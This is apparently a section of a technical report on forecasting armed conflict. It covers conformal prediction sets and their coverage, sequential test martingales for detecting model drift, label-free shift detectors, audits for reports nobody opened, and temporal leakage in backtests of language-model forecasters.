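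That clearly improves forecasting, but a team watching only the width of these sets might never notice that conditions had changed. It would also need to track the errors of an unadjusted model. The method doesn't work with boosted decision trees like CAST's because it requires a different type of regression.

### How average coverage misleads

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contained the truth. Suppose 170 of 190 countries are peaceful and their sets always contain the right answer, zero deaths. If the set also contains the right answer for one of the 20 countries in conflict, coverage is 171 out of 190, or 90%. A forecaster could then truthfully report 90% coverage for a model whose sets were wrong for 19 of the 20 countries in conflict.

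The problem is worst for short periods, when most countries have no conflict deaths. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* counts 77 countries with at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025. For yearly forecasts, a model that always covered the other 113 countries would still have to cover about three-quarters of those 77 to reach 90% coverage overall.

Real conflict forecasts show the same pattern. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, used one of the models that make up VIEWS, with 64 inputs, some of them drawn from news topics. The data were country-months from 2000 to 2022, most of them without deaths. They built 90% sets in several ways:

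| Method | All country-months | Without deaths | With deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Log-normal errors | 94% | 99% | 63% |
| Negative binomial counts | 92% | 99% | 44% |
| Poisson counts | 90% | 99% | 32% |
| Resampled past errors | 90% | 100% | 29% |
| Quantile forest | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| Conformal, bin by bin | 90% | 90% | 90% |

One method met the overall coverage target exactly but covered just 29% of conflict months, the lowest share of any method. The quantile forest, which estimates the range of outcomes directly, did much better, though it covered only 80% of months with 149 or more deaths.

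Randahl and colleagues developed the bin-by-bin method in the last row. It sorts the calibration cases into bins by the number of deaths that occurred, such as 0, 1–2 and 3–7. Nobody knows which bin a new case will fall into, so the method tests the possible outcomes in each bin against past errors from that bin alone. It then combines the outcomes that pass into one set, which can have gaps, such as "no deaths, or 8 to 20". These sets have to be wider than those of the other methods to cover the wars.

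These results provide little evidence about performance under new conditions. Randahl and colleagues assigned country-months at random to training, calibration and testing, so a model could train on March and May of a war and be tested on April. They acknowledge that this ignores time order. They also mention one test in time order, which gave similar results except for slightly low coverage in the tails.

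Coverage by bin can still hide a model's failure to predict new wars. If 25 countries have conflict deaths in a month and two of those wars are new, a model that covers the other 23 and misses both new ones has 92% coverage in conflict countries. Forecasters should therefore report coverage for onsets separately. Raising that coverage is harder, because to cover 90% of onsets in countries whose inputs look peaceful, a forecaster would have to include fighting in the prediction sets of about 90% of all countries with similar inputs.

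Each group also needs at least nine calibration cases to produce a 90% set of limited width. With fewer, position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, is past the last of the group's n sorted errors. Forecasters can merge groups with similar errors, but the guarantee then applies only to the merged group as a whole.

### Prediction sets for conflict states

Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, forecast sequences of conflict states instead of death tolls. They used Uppsala data on state-based deaths in 191 countries from January 1990 to July 2025 and put each country-month into one of four states:

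- Peace: no deaths this month or last month.
- Escalation: deaths this month after a month without any.
- War: deaths in both months.
- De-escalation: no deaths this month after a month with some.

"War" here can mean a single death in each of two months. Basarkar and colleagues kept 86 countries after dropping those with fewer than five months not at peace or more than 99% of months at peace. They also say they excluded Ukraine because it was at war in every month, which cannot be right for the years before 2014.

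Months within a country's history are not exchangeable, since war tends to follow war, so the study shuffles longer blocks instead. It adds a possible future to the country's history and cuts the whole sequence into blocks that each begin with the same state. Reordering the blocks doesn't change how often one state follows another, so every ordering is equally likely if the chance of moving from one state to the next depends only on the current state and never changes. The method keeps a possible future in the 80% set unless the original ordering looks more unusual than about 80% of the shuffled ones.

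This solves dependence between months, but it still assumes that the chances of moving between states stay constant for 35 years, an assumption that concept drift would break.

Basarkar and colleagues compared these sets with ones from an ordinary Markov model, which estimates the same probabilities and keeps the most probable futures until their probabilities add up to 80%. Using data up to December 2024, they tested both on the following one to six months. The conformal sets' coverage was close to every target, while the ordinary sets' coverage was too high at low targets. This is encouraging, but with only 86 countries, chance alone could move a result near 80% by eight or nine points either way. The test also covered only one half-year and did not separate countries at war from countries at peace.

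The study then made 80% sets for the six months after July 2025 for the Central African Republic, Myanmar, Ethiopia and Colombia, and twelve-month sets for Ethiopia and the Central African Republic. Both countries with twelve-month sets had fighting in the last month of data. At twelve months, most futures in the ordinary model's sets had returned to peace in both countries, while most futures in the conformal sets still had conflict. Ordinary Markov forecasts drift towards a country's long-run average, and the conformal sets drifted much less.

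The safer reading of this contrast is that the conformal method did not rule out continued fighting. Basarkar and colleagues go too far when they read it as a high chance of peace under one method and a high chance of conflict under the other, because the comparison counts the futures in each set without weighting them by probability. A set with 30 unlikely paths to war and one very likely path to peace would wrongly suggest that war was likely. The study does not compare these forecasts with what happened.

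The one real advantage of conformal sets in new conditions is that they can include a change of state that a country has never had. The ordinary model gives any such change zero probability. The conformal method avoids this by adding each possible future to the history before estimating the probabilities.

The conformal method's forecasts are uninformative for countries with long histories of peace. Sweden, for example, was at peace in all 420 months used for calibration. The ordinary model's six-month set contained only unbroken peace, with no uncertainty. The conformal set contained many futures that ended in conflict and only one that ended in peace. The method divides a country's history at its conflict months. Sweden had none, so the method treated the whole history as one block when testing those futures, and it gave much the same set after 420 months of peace as after six. The 80%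 guarantee still held, but the set was useless as a forecast. About 105 of the 191 countries have similar histories, and they are the ones where an onset of conflict would be most surprising.

### Probability distributions for each grid square

In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) estimate a full distribution of deaths for each of 13,110 grid squares in Africa and the Middle East. They work at a crisis early-warning centre at the German armed forces' university in Munich. One model estimates the chance of any deaths in a square in a given month, and another, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many. The forecast for each square consists of 1,000 draws. If the chance of any deaths is 3%, 30 draws come from the second model and the other 970 are zeros.

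These forecasts ranked first at grid level in the latest VIEWS competition. In tests on 2018 to 2023, they beat simple benchmarks based on past violence in nearly every comparison. Yet their advantage was smallest when violence was most extreme. In 2018, 2019 and 2020, their CRPS, the competition's main error score, was 10% to 12% lower than that of a forecast of no deaths anywhere. In 2021 and 2022, when average deaths per square were seven to nine times the 2020 level, it was only 1.6% and 0.9% lower. Giving a 10% chance to tolls as high as those that occurred would have cut the score by about 19%, so the forecasts evidently gave very little probability to the tolls seen in the worst months.

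The study also describes individual misses, such as a square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, where more than 99% of the draws for 2018 were zeros but a significant number of people died. A 90% interval does not show such risks, because its upper end is zero whenever the forecast chance of violence is below 5%. The full distribution at least shows that the model gave violence a small chance.

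Other conflict models produce uncertainty estimates that nobody has checked. HydraNet, the neural network in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, makes 128 forecasts for each square, each time with random parts of the network switched off. The spread of these forecasts indicates how uncertain the prediction is, but the evaluation scored only the average of the 128 forecasts.

### Declining to forecast

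*Abstention* means a model gives no forecast when its uncertainty is too high or the case is too unfamiliar. The forecaster chooses a limit, such as a maximum width for the prediction set, and passes every case beyond it to a person. A stricter limit usually lowers the error rate on the remaining cases but leaves more cases for people to handle. Mittermaier and colleagues suggest abstention as a way to make conflict forecasts more useful but have not tested it.

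Abstention could easily make a conflict forecasting model look better than it is. Suppose a model makes no forecast for the 20 countries in conflict and predicts peace for the other 170. If one of those 170 goes to war, 99.4% of the model's forecasts are still correct, and its only error is the new war. Having the model abstain when its stated uncertainty is high would not prevent this kind of error. In the Cameroon square, more than 99% of the model's draws were zero, so its stated uncertainty was low and it would have issued a forecast. Having it abstain on unfamiliar cases could catch some of these errors, but not all.

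A conformal coverage guarantee may also not hold for the cases a model answers if it abstains on others. Imagine 100 cases, 50 of which get prediction sets so wide that they always contain the outcome, while the other 50 produce ten misses. Overall coverage is 90%. If the model abstains on the 50 cases with wide sets, coverage on the other 50 is only 80%. The forecaster therefore has to measure coverage again on the cases the model answers.

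Reports that a prioritisation model declines to score need a separate queue, since they could otherwise end up at the bottom of the list. At an agency that receives 100,000 reports a day, declining 2% would put 2,000 reports in this queue, which would take about 67 hours to read at two minutes each. The size of the queue is also a useful sign of drift, because the agency can measure it without waiting for outcomes. If the share of declined reports rises from its normal 2% to 6%, something in the reports has probably changed, and the agency can find out the same day.

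## Tracking forecast errors when outcomes are late or missing

When a model's 90% prediction sets start to miss more than 10% of outcomes, the misses are direct evidence that the model no longer fits. Deciding how many misses are too many is harder when someone checks the record every month, because an ordinary significance test assumes that the forecaster fixes the number of outcomes beforehand and tests once. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) simulated forecasters who stop as soon as the evidence looks strong enough, and found that common tests with a nominal 5% error rate gave false results up to 15% of the time. Test martingales remain valid no matter how often someone checks the record. The published experiments with them described below used data from economics, health surveys, image recognition and similar fields, but none used conflict or intelligence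 data.

### A score that grows with each miss

A *test martingale* is a running score that rarely grows large unless the assumption being tested is false. Suppose the assumption is that a country's 90% prediction sets miss 10% of the time. The score starts at 1. Each month the forecaster multiplies it by 3 if the outcome fell outside the set, and by 7/9 if it fell inside. If the assumption is true, the average multiplier is

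0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 7/9 = 0.3 + 0.7 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. The alarm sounds when it reaches 20.

The chance of ever giving a false alarm is then at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality. If 1,000 forecasters with sound models each stop when their score reaches 20, their average score stays at 1. Their scores should therefore add up to about 1,000, so no more than about 50 forecasters can have reached 20. This limit holds however many years they continue and however often they check their scores.

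The multipliers suit one particular kind of failure. The 3 is 0.30/0.10 and the 7/9 is 0.70/0.90, so they compare a miss rate of 30% with the promised 10%. If misses do rise to 30%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.3 ln 3 + 0.7 ln(7/9) ≈ 0.154

per outcome. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm takes about 20 outcomes. For one country with forecasts a month ahead, that means about 20 months, plus the month's horizon and the few weeks that the Uppsala programme needs to release its provisional data. Luck matters a good deal. Three misses in a row at the start take the score to 27, while the chance that the alarm has sounded by the 20th outcome is only a little better than even.

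Smaller failures can escape altogether. With these multipliers the score shrinks on average unless the miss rate exceeds about 18.6%, so a model that misses 15% of the time may never set off the alarm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, give a general form that can adapt. They multiply the score by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where ε is the promised error rate, z is the loss (here 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit), and λ is a stake that the forecaster may change each month using past outcomes only. Setting ε = 0.10 and λ = 20/9 gives the 3 and the 7/9. A smaller stake can detect smaller failures, but slowly. Even with the best possible stake, a rise in misses from 10% to 20% takes about 67 outcomes to detect.

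The score also tests whether the chance of a miss is at most 10% each month, whatever happened in earlier months, which is a stricter requirement than a 10% miss rate over the long run. Conflict forecasts probably fail this test even when nothing has changed, because a model that underestimates a new war in May is likely to do so again in June. An alarm after three such misses points to a weakness in the forecasts, since the forecaster could have widened the set after the first. But it isn't evidence of drift if the model behaved the same way in every earlier war.

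### Late changes and long horizons

A long normal period makes the score slow to respond to a later rise in misses. While the miss rate is 10%, the logarithm of the score falls by about 0.116 a month, so after five normal years a typical score is about 0.0009. If misses then rise to 30%, the score takes about 45 months to climb back to 1 and another 20 months to reach 20. After ten normal years, reaching 20 takes about 110 months in total.

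Forecasters can shorten this delay by accepting a weaker guarantee against false alarms. The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* starts a new score at 1 every month and adds up all the scores still running. It will eventually give a false alarm, but with a threshold of 240, the first comes after at least 240 months on average. It detects the same rise in misses within about 36 months, whenever the rise begins. This method probably suits a conflict forecasting team better, because the team has little use for a guarantee that lasts forever.

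The team retrains the VIEWS models yearly, so no version stays in use for even 20 months. The team could carry the score over from one version to the next, but it would then be testing its whole routine of building and retraining models, which may be more useful than testing a single version.

When forecasts look more than one month ahead, a single surprise can produce several misses in a row. A forecaster who works three months ahead issues three forecasts before the outcome of the first is known, so one event could cause three misses and multiply the score by 27, which would break the 5% guarantee. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) avoids this by dividing forecasts h months ahead into h series, each containing every h-th forecast, and keeping a separate score for each. The alarm depends on the average of the highest values that the scores have reached, and the threshold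 rises by a factor of e × ln h. At three months ahead, the threshold rises from 20 to about 60. Each series then needs about 27 outcomes at average growth and gets only four a year, so the alarm takes more than six years. At 36 months ahead, each series gets only one outcome every three years. It is more practical to monitor the one-month forecasts as a proxy for the rest, although a model can fail at long range first.

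*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) is the closest published analogue to monthly conflict forecasting. It tests forecasts of inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The failures came in distinct episodes. One family of complex models was systematically overconfident, and failed most clearly during the global financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. Simple models, including one that forecasts no change, generally had accurate uncertainty estimates. Conventional tests on the whole record often missed these episodes, partly because forecasts that are too low in one period can offset forecasts that are too high in a later one.

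### Pooling countries

With 190 countries, a forecaster gets 190 outcomes a month instead of one. Multiplying the score by 3 or 7/9 for every country is valid only if the countries' misses are independent. Suppose they are perfectly linked, so that every set misses in one month out of ten and none misses in the other nine. Each country still has a 10% miss rate, but the first bad month multiplies the score by 3 to the power of 190, and the resulting alarm is almost certainly false. A global jump in food prices would have a similar but milder effect.

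Averaging the countries' multipliers within each month solves this. If m is the share of countries whose sets missed, the month's multiplier is

1 + λ(m − 0.10)

and its average is 1 whenever the expected share of misses is 10%, however closely the countries are linked. If m rises to a steady 30%, a stake of 20/9 multiplies the score by 1.44 a month and the alarm sounds in the ninth month. A stake of 5 doubles the score every month and needs only five months. The averaged score gives up much of the apparent gain from 190 countries, but that gain depended on an independence that the countries don't have.

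As with coverage, a worldwide average can hide failures in the countries at war. Suppose 20 countries are in conflict and their miss rate rises from 10% to 50%, while the other 170 stay at 10%. The overall miss rate rises only to 14%, and with a stake of 20/9 the alarm takes 34 months to sound. A score for the 20 countries alone triggers the alarm in five months. The forecaster must choose the group before the outcomes are known, such as the countries that had fighting in the previous month, and the sets must already have a 10% miss rate within that group. Standard conformal sets would probably not meet this last condition, since they miss far more often in countries with conflict deaths.

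Keeping a separate score for each country shows where a model is failing, but it multiplies the false alarms. Timans and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds over time for each score, but not across many scores at once. With 190 scores and a threshold of 20, a forecaster could expect up to nine or ten false alarms over the life of the system. Raising the threshold to 190 × 20 = 3,800 lowers the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but detecting that the model is failing in a single country then takes about 54 months.

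### Separating harmless change from harmful change

A test martingale can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. If a model's inputs shift towards countries that are easy to forecast, its errors will differ from past errors, and many versions of the test will respond. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor designed to adapt to mild covariate shift and raise alarms only for harmful change.

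WATCH runs two scores side by side. The main score ranks each new forecast error among past errors, which uses more information than counting hits and misses. The other score uses only the inputs, and rises when new cases lie unusually far from their nearest neighbours in the past data. Once the input score passes a set level, WATCH starts reweighting the past errors. A classifier estimates how much more common each kind of input has become, and errors from the inputs that have become more common count for more. If poor countries used to supply a quarter of the cases and now supply half, past errors for those countries get more weight, and the main score compares new errors with those expected from the model on the new mix.

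The two scores together suggest a diagnosis:

| Input score | Main score after reweighting | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| Low | High | Concept drift |

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH and an ordinary test martingale on 3,000 cases from an American survey of medical spending. After the 500th case, they changed the mix of people in a way that did not make the prediction sets less reliable. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH did not, and it narrowed its prediction sets while keeping their coverage at 90%. In a test on photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when the brightness changes were slight and more than half of the pictures were unaltered, but it raised one when the changes were severe and only 30% were unaltered. The ordinary martingale raised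 an alarm even when the changes were slight.

They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect concept drift, with the chance of ever giving a false alarm set at 1%:

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary test martingale | Testing the miss rate directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was three to five times faster than the direct test but no faster than the ordinary martingale, so its main advantage is that it raises fewer needless alarms. Under the weaker guarantee, which limits only how often false alarms occur, WATCH's speed advantage over the direct test was much smaller, and it disappeared on the bicycle data. At one outcome a month, 116 cases would take nearly ten years to collect.

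The diagnosis is less certain than the table of scores suggests. A low input score does not rule out a change in the inputs, so an undetected input shift could be mistaken for concept drift. More seriously for security forecasting, a blockade would probably raise both scores, and WATCH would classify it as extreme covariate shift even if the relationship between inputs and outcomes had also changed.

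Conflict histories also violate one of WATCH's assumptions. The theorem behind its main score, which Prinster and colleagues corrected in a later version of the paper, allows new cases to depend on which values occurred in the past but not on their order. Order matters in a country's history, since fighting last month is a much stronger sign of fighting this month than the same fighting ten years ago. A forecaster could apply WATCH to the model's errors instead, but would first have to show that each month's error doesn't depend on the previous month's.

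### New data in the reference set

Many test martingales rank each new case among all the cases seen so far. They therefore share a weakness with batch tests that update their reference data, because cases from after the change gradually become part of the reference. If the reference starts with 60 months of data, 20 months of a new kind of war would eventually make up a quarter of it.

The remedy is to keep the reference fixed, but a sample of 60 months never represents normal conditions perfectly. If its values happen to be a little low, every later month will look a little high, and a score that multiplies these small differences will eventually raise a false alarm. Shaer and colleagues dealt with this in 2026 by penalizing each bet for the possible error in the reference. The score then grows only if new cases rank, on average, further from the middle of the reference than that error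 could explain. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 4 percentage points of rank with 1,000 reference cases and about 18 with 60. With only 60 reference months, new months would therefore have to lie, on average, beyond the 68th percentile of the old ones before the score could grow.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) keeps the fixed reference and the penalty, and addresses the slow response to late changes. It divides the initial score of 1 among many bettors, one for each possible starting date. Each bettor's share stays untouched until its date arrives, so the bettor that starts just after the change has lost nothing during the normal period. Because the shares add up to 1, the limit on the probability of ever giving a false alarm still holds, apart from a small allowance for an unrepresentative reference set.

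In simulations, Shaer and colleagues' method took a median of 24 cases to detect a change that came at once, and 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 normal cases. The new method's delay rose by only two to four cases each time the normal period became 2.7 times longer. In a test with 1,000 reference images, where photographs became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the new method took 51 images to detect the change and the older one took 245. Liu and colleagues also prove that the delay must grow somewhat for any detector that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm.

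The method would help much less with monthly conflict data. Dividing the starting sum in the same way for the 3 and 7/9 score would cut the delay after ten normal years from about 110 months to about 74. It would not shorten the delay after five normal years, because the bettor for month 61 starts with less than a thousandth of the total. The method suits streams of reports or images, where thousands of normal cases arrive before anything changes.

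In these experiments, the detector monitored scores computed from the inputs, such as a classifier's uncertainty about each photograph, and did not use outcomes. Mathematically, a forecaster could instead monitor forecast errors once they are known.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, remove the penalty by calculating exactly how likely each rank is, given the ranks before it. With 60 reference months, the first new month has a 1 in 61 chance of exceeding them all if nothing has changed. If it does, the next month's chance rises to 2 in 62, because the first result suggests that the reference values may have been low. A score built on these probabilities needs no allowance for error. It detected changes sooner than Shaer and colleagues' method in every simulated setting where both were tested. One version also detected changes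 in spread that left the average unchanged, which the older method almost always missed. Kuang and Xia also prove that a reference of fixed size limits the power of any method that makes no assumptions about the shape of the data. A country's short record therefore limits what any such method can detect, however long the monitoring lasts.

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept drift

When outcomes are years away or will never be known, analysts can still check a model's inputs for drift. These checks cannot detect pure concept drift, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same.

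Suppose a detector receives m inputs, x₁ to x_m, and no outcomes. Let a(x₁, …, x_m) be the probability that it raises an alarm when it receives them. Before the change, inputs follow P(X) and outcomes follow P(Y|X). After it, inputs still follow P(X) but outcomes follow a different rule, Q(Y|X). The chance of an alarm before the change is

Σ a(x₁, …, x_m) P(x₁) × … × P(x_m)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The outcomes do not appear, because the detector never receives them. Replacing P(Y|X) with Q(Y|X) therefore leaves the sum exactly as it was, and the chance of an alarm after the change equals the chance before it. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches 5% of such changes, whether it receives ten inputs or ten billion.

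The result still holds when the inputs are dependent, with the joint probability of the whole sequence replacing the product. It also covers the model's confidence, distances to the training data and anything else a computer can calculate from the inputs.

Detectors that don't use outcomes can still be useful, because the inputs and their link to the outcome often change together. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that such detectors rely on this. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift detection, considers only changes in the inputs when there are no outcomes.

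In conflict models, the deaths that are an outcome in March become an input in April, so if the link between conditions and violence changes, the inputs soon change as well. A detector that monitors inputs can pick up this change, but it still relies on outcome data and has to wait for the same data release. A model that ranks field reports has no such feedback, because Tuesday's report doesn't include whether Monday's report turned out to matter.

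### Disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that tries to separate harmful input changes from harmless ones without using outcomes. It relies on the idea that models which fit the training data about equally well will make the same predictions where those data settle the answer, but may make different ones elsewhere. Different predictions on new cases therefore suggest that the training data do not adequately support the deployed model's predictions for those cases.

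Training many networks would take a lot of computation, so D3M trains one whose final layer represents a range of plausible settings. Drawing from that range gives many slightly different models. D3M takes a batch of familiar cases, counts how often each of these models disagrees with the main prediction, and records the highest rate. It repeats this for many familiar batches. In use, it finds the highest disagreement rate for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if that rate exceeds, for example, 90% of the recorded ones.

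Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets, each with new data on which the model was known to do worse. With batches of 50, D3M detected the change 69% of the time for heart patients from other hospitals, 74% for a new set of everyday photographs, and 99% for tissue slides from other hospitals. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, detected it 82%, 83% and 96% of the time. D3M's detection rate for the heart patients was 38% with batches of 10 and 25% with batches of 20, and it varied widely between runs. Unlike Detectron, D3M doesn't need the training data once it is in use, which could help an agency keep classified training data off the systems where the model runs.

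A hospital trial tested whether D3M would avoid false alarms. The model it monitored predicted deaths within 14 days and was trained on records from before 2018. The model's accuracy barely fell on later patients, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in other age groups, accuracy fell sharply, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

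The theory behind D3M assumes that the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so it offers no protection against concept drift. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the method fails when the plausible models already disagree on familiar cases as much as on new ones. It then detects harmful change hardly more often than it gives false alarms, however large the batch. A conflict model could fail in the opposite way, because every plausible model may predict peace for a country with a long peace, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the forecasts are still reliable.

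### A few true outcomes and many guessed ones

A small number of true outcomes overcomes the impossibility result, and guessed outcomes can make them go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model guess the outcomes of many cases, and use the few true ones to correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

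error rate = guessed rate on unchecked cases + (true rate − guessed rate) on checked cases

Suppose a model sorts 1,600 reports by urgency and people check 100 of its decisions. A second model estimates that 12% of the 1,500 unchecked decisions are wrong. It also estimates that 10% of the 100 checked decisions are wrong, but people find that 15% are. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. This correction makes the estimate right on average however poor the second model's guesses are, and good guesses make it more precise. The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error since monitoring began exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance.

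In the experiments, each step supplied one true outcome and 15 unlabelled cases. When the researchers gradually added noise to photographs, the true error passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true outcomes raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no true outcomes never raised an alarm. In another test, a language model began to receive questions it couldn't answer, and its error passed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true outcomes at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the guesses were better and the method raised its alarm at about step 450.

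The method shortens the delay by only about an eighth to a fifth. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most tests, compared with the 5% used above. The method still needed hundreds of true outcomes, which is too many for monthly forecasts of a single country, but an agency that receives 100,000 reports a day could check hundreds of them within a week or two.

The guarantee holds only if the checked cases come from the same distribution as the unchecked ones at each step. Using whichever outcomes happen to be available can easily break this condition.

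### Reports that nobody opened

Analysts open only the reports that a prioritisation model ranks highest, so the model's owners never learn the outcomes of the rest. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. The owners can count the top-ranked reports that wasted analysts' time, but not the important reports that the model ranked near the bottom.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 daily reports are important, and the model places 80 of them among the 200 that analysts open. An armed group then adopts a new tactic, and 50 more important reports arrive each day, worded in a way that leads the model to rank them near the bottom. Analysts still open 200 reports and find 80 important ones. The share of important reports that they see has fallen from 80% to 53%, but nothing in their records has changed. The proof about inputs also applies here, because a test martingale or any other monitor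 that uses only the opened reports will behave as it did before.

A random audit can supply the missing outcomes. Suppose an analyst reads 200 reports a day, drawn at random from the 99,800 unopened ones. At two minutes each, this takes nearly seven hours. Before the change, 20 of the unopened reports were important, and the analyst would find one about every 25 days. Afterwards 70 are important, and the analyst would find one about every seven days. A test martingale that compares these two rates would reach 20 after about 40 days. That is slow for a tactic that may kill people, but without the audit the agency might never detect it.

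The agency can focus the audit where mistakes are more likely, as long as every unopened report has some chance of being selected and the agency records that chance. For example, it might draw 100 reports from the 5,000 ranked just below the cut-off and 100 from the remaining 94,800. Each important report found in the upper group then counts as 50, and each one found in the lower group counts as 948. The total is an estimate, right on average, of how many important reports were missed. This design finds ordinary ranking errors faster, but it is slower to find reports that the model has ranked at the very bottom, as in the example of the new tactic. An agency that worries mainly about opponents who adapt should therefore spread most of the audit evenly across the unopened reports.

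An audit sample also meets the condition for prediction-powered monitoring. A language model could judge every unopened report, and the 200 that people read would correct its bias. If the language model also misses the new tactic, the estimate is still right on average but hardly more precise than the audit alone. Auditors should not see the rankings, because knowing that a report was ranked 90,000th will incline them to agree with that ranking.

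## Language models as forecasters

Besides sorting reports, a language model can make forecasts. If asked whether a ceasefire will hold until June, it gives a probability and an explanation. The best systems built on such models now forecast about as accurately as leading human experts on general questions, but there is much less evidence of how well they forecast wars. It is also harder to tell when such a system is out of date than when VIEWS or CAST is, because few people outside the developer know what data the model was trained on.

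### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

Developers usually keep a language model's training text secret, so, as with RAND's ISF, a drift test has no training cases to compare with new ones. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, had no access to the training data of the two models studied and used counts of English-language news articles as a rough substitute.

A language model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends, is only slightly useful for detecting when the model no longer fits current conditions. Every later event is missing from the training data, even another day of an unchanged war, so the date can't distinguish new events that make forecasts less reliable from those that don't. The cutoff is also imprecise because people keep writing about events for years, so the training data probably contains much less about the last months before the cutoff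 than about earlier months.

Many forecasting systems also let the model search for recent news. The forecast then depends on the search results as well as the training text, so a fault in the search tool can spoil it even when the world hasn't changed. An agency can check whether the documents it gives the model have changed by running batch tests and unfamiliarity scores with last year's documents as the reference. These checks don't show whether the model's training covered the new kind of document. Each upgrade to a newer model also replaces one unknown training set with another.

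### Temporal leakage in backtests

A backtest scores a model on past events as if they were still in the future. *Temporal leakage* occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. For example, if a model trained on text up to 2025 is asked to estimate the risk of Russia invading Ukraine as of January 2022, its training data already covers the invasion. Telling the model to ignore this information does not reliably solve the problem, according to research summarised in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026).

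Testing a language model only on events after its training cutoff prevents it from learning the outcomes in training, but a model that searches the web may still find later information. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes several ways hindsight can affect these tests. A web page with an old address may show text that its publisher updated later. A search engine may rank an obscure article first because later events made it prominent. Researchers may also write their questions from articles that report the outcome, so the choice of events depends on what happened later.

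Even a little leakage matters when forecasters are close together. The usual measure of error is the Brier score,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents a system with accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecaster median 0.111, but this was a backtest in which leakage affected 1.65% of search results. If leaks gave away the answer on just 3% of questions, they would account for the whole difference. A system that read 20 results per question would meet at least one leaking page on 28% of questions if leaks were independent, though many of those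 pages would not contain the answer.

Leakage also spoils later monitoring. Suppose leakage makes a model's miss rate look like 10% in a backtest when the true rate is 20%, and the agency sets up a test martingale to detect a rise above 10%. The alarm will very probably sound eventually, even though nothing has changed since the model went into use.

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 287 questions dated 1 July 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. The models could search an archive of news pages captured before that date, and live web pages that another language model had screened for later information without seeing the question or the answer. The screening model withheld 16% of pages. When it reviewed 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it found later information in only 14 that it had let through. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement from search,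 and it can't contain later information, so leaks can't explain most of the improvement.

### Accuracy compared with expert forecasters

Live tests avoid leakage because the outcome doesn't exist when the model answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called ForecastBench. In October 2025 the best models were 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, four months earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

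The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work together and update. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

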